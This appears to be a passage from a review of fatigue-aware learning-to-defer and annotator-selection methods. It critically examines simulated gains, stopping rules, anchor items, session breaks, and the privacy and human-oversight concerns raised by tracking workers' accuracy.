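The gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance. The team also chose these annotators from the 18 with large drops in accuracy, so the gains would probably be much smaller with typical annotators.

The replay was easier than a test on a new session would be, because the team trained the system with accuracy curves calculated from the same 200 answers per person used in the replay. The system had therefore already learned when each annotator would do badly. In the main simulation, feedback about the expert's recent answers added at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from having the accuracy pattern in advance.

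The system did less well when the simulated experts departed from that pattern. When their accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five images, the gains during the drop fell to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.15 points. In another test, the session continued past the 50 positions used in training. With the third expert's accuracy 10 points lower than before, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral, while the version with separate settings kept using its last setting and stayed slightly ahead of ordinary deferral.

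For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tired during each working day. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a given finding scores higher than one without it. The average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.792 with ordinary deferral and 0.836 with the recurrent version. But the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, compared with about 70 to 89 per cent for the real radiologists on whom the team based the scale. The researchers call this a stress test rather than an estimate of real performance. On a hate speech task with three made-up accuracy curves, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points.

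In all these simulations, the expert's accuracy depended on time but not on the item. Suppose an expert gets 98 per cent of easy cases right and 70 per cent of hard ones, for an average of 84 per cent. If the model's confidence on a hard case is 75 per cent, a system that uses the expert's average will send the case to the expert, who is less likely than the model to be right. The replay of real answers avoids this problem because it includes the mistakes people made on particular images.

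### Counting the cases an expert has handled

The time of day is a poor measure of tiredness if an expert handles 20 cases on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, therefore count the cases sent to the expert. Cases that the model handles add nothing to the count. The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

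accuracy = minimum + (peak − minimum) / (1 + e^(k × (workload − midpoint)))

Here k sets how steeply accuracy falls, and the midpoint is the workload at which it is halfway between the peak and the minimum. With one of the paper's example curves and a session of 200 cases, the expert's accuracy would be:

| Cases already handled | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

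The system has to plan ahead, because sending the expert many easy cases early would leave them tired when hard ones arrived. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision and penalties for using the expert too much or too little. For example, they had the expert handle between 55 and 65 per cent of cases so that the model would handle about 40 per cent.

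On four sets of images, the method was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best earlier method, averaged over different divisions of the work. The gain was larger when the expert tired faster. In a test on one of the sets, it was 0.8 points when the expert stayed accurate and 5.0 points when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90 to below 50 per cent within 80 steps. Average accuracy did not fall nearly as steeply in the work records of crowd workers and mammogram readers.

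Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from an older study, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. Their method again did best, but the expert was still simulated and the images showed colon tissue. The larger mammography studies found much less decline, if any.

Unlike Mou and colleagues' recurrent network, this system gets no feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can't detect that someone is tiring unusually fast. It also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions, so it would treat an expert just back from lunch as no less tired than before. Mou and colleagues' system can learn that accuracy recovers around midday if it does so regularly, but it doesn't account for how sending someone more cases tires them.

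Both methods are designed for making decisions, not for collecting training labels. Active learning requests labels for items the model can't label reliably. If the annotator is tired, training on the model's own prediction would improve it little, so it is better to postpone the query or ask someone else.

### Choosing among 30 annotators

The master's thesis *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes methods that choose the query and the annotator together, often by multiplying the query's usefulness by the annotator's expected accuracy. For example, a query with a usefulness of 0.9 and an annotator who is 60 per cent accurate would score 0.54. A query with a usefulness of 0.7 and an annotator who is 90 per cent accurate would score 0.63, so the method would choose the second pair.

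The thesis proposes a system that selects the query first and then ranks the available annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system was tested on five data sets with three groups of 30 simulated annotators. A working day consisted of three periods of 204 labels. Once an annotator had provided 50 labels in the current and previous periods, their accuracy fell by one step, and it fell by another step for every 20 further labels. No published figure for this effect was found, so the simulations used steps of 2 and 4 per cent.

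| | 2% steps | 4% steps |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in correct labels, compared with using past accuracy alone | 37% | 42% |
| Increase in the trained model's accuracy | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The large increase in correct labels may be due more to a weak baseline than to the new system. The baseline chooses people by past accuracy alone, which can send most queries to the same few annotators. Anyone who provided all 408 labels in two periods would reach the eighteenth step and lose 36 or 72 points of accuracy. If all 30 annotators shared those labels equally, each would provide about 14, and nobody would get tired. The thesis did not test such a rotation, which would be much simpler than the new system and wouldn't require data on annotators' moods.

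The system also used the same assumptions about mood and fatigue that generated the simulated mistakes. The results therefore show how useful information about mood and fatigue would be if a project knew exactly how they affected people.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

Giving people a rest is simpler than predicting when they will need one. In the study of baggage screeners, the group that chose its own breaks also had longer sessions, so the comparison can't show how much the breaks helped. The quality of the trainee radiologists' reports partly recovered around midday, but their breaks weren't assigned at random, so the breaks may not have caused the recovery.

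Very short sessions could have a cost if people need time to warm up. Suppose accuracy follows the example curve from Zhang and colleagues, and each break restores people fully but also restarts the warm-up. Average accuracy would then be:

| Cases per session | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 93% | 98% | 92% | 81% |

The best session length depends on how accuracy changes as people work, which a project would have to measure for its own task. To test whether breaks help, it could randomly assign people to rest or continue at a given point, then give everyone new items of known difficulty. Detecting a difference between 85 and 90 per cent accuracy would take about 690 labels from each group, or more if labels from the same person tend to be similar.

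### An "about equal" answer

People who can't tell two options apart may be less likely to guess if they can say so. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" answer to their model of how people choose. With the setting they used in their simulations, the model predicts the following answers:

| Difference in score between the options | Wrong, with two possible answers | Wrong, with "about equal" added | "About equal" |
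|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 22% |

The extra answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning in the simulations, but the simulated people used it exactly as the model assumed. The study with real people offered only two answers. The crowd workers who could skip texts rarely did, so real people may use such an option much less than the model predicts.

Annotators can also rate their confidence in each label. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* cites work by Calma and colleagues in which these ratings helped more when more of the labels were wrong. It also cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, unlike in the email study, where higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

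### Anchor items and feedback

Anchor items reveal changes in accuracy, and they can also help a deferral system detect when an expert has recovered. The system gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it cannot detect that they have rested. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to the expert to check. An anchor item would provide the same information without putting a real decision at risk.

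Projects can also tell annotators how they did on anchor items. This feedback may help them learn, but it can also change their standards, as it did in the experiment with coloured dots. A project that introduces feedback should therefore track missed positives and false alarms separately. It will also need new anchors once annotators know the answers to the old ones.

### When to stop asking

Herde and colleagues describe the goal of a labelling project as minimising the cost of the labels plus the cost of the model's mistakes. Another batch is worth buying only if it should reduce the second cost by more than it adds to the first. Bıyık and colleagues apply the same idea to single questions. Their robot stops when

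expected information from a question − cost of asking it

is negative for every available question. They proved that stopping at this point is optimal. On average, each answer leaves less for the next ones to add, so if no question is worth its cost now, none will be later.

This reasoning depends on the person's preferences staying the same and on questions not becoming easier to answer. Neither is certain with human annotators. A tired annotator may need less effort to answer after a break, so the project should pause rather than stop. If an annotator's standards have changed, a question that was no longer worth asking may become useful again. The rule is therefore better suited to ending a project than ending a session.

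In simulations with 100 artificial users per task, the rule stopped close to the best point. The main test based the effort of answering a question on how hard it was to interpret and did not account for tiredness.

A simpler rule would end a session when the annotator's confidence drops below, say, 70 per cent. It would fail for annotators who don't notice they are doing worse.

Easy anchor items can be used to check annotators without relying on confidence. Suppose a session ends if someone gets at least two of five easy anchors wrong. With two possible labels, an attentive annotator who gets 98 per cent of such items right would fail the check about once in 260 times. Someone who guessed on every item would fail it 81 per cent of the time, but someone who guessed on 40 per cent of items would fail only 29 per cent of the time. The check would therefore take much longer to catch people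 whose attention wanders than people who have stopped trying.

### Worker records and human oversight

Tracking accuracy over time creates a detailed record of each person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* suggests collecting even more data, including pupil size and heart rate variability, to better estimate mood and fatigue. Short-term accuracy estimates are also too noisy for judging individuals, and strict pass marks can drive away workers who were just unlucky.

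Passing a tired expert's cases to the model also means people check less of its work. The deferral rule compares the expert's accuracy with the model's confidence, so it chooses wrongly if the model is overconfident. Suppose the model is 90 per cent confident about a group of cases but right about only 70 per cent of them. An expert who is 80 per cent accurate would do better, but the rule would leave those cases to the model, and nobody would see its mistakes.

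Mou and colleagues say that experts should be able to override the model, but experts can only do so on cases they see. Zhang and colleagues set a lower limit on the expert's share of the work, which guarantees that someone reviews a certain number of cases but not that they review them carefully. When several experts are available, Mou and colleagues suggest tracking each one separately and sending each case to whoever is currently most reliable. A tired expert's cases could then go to a rested colleague instead of the model.
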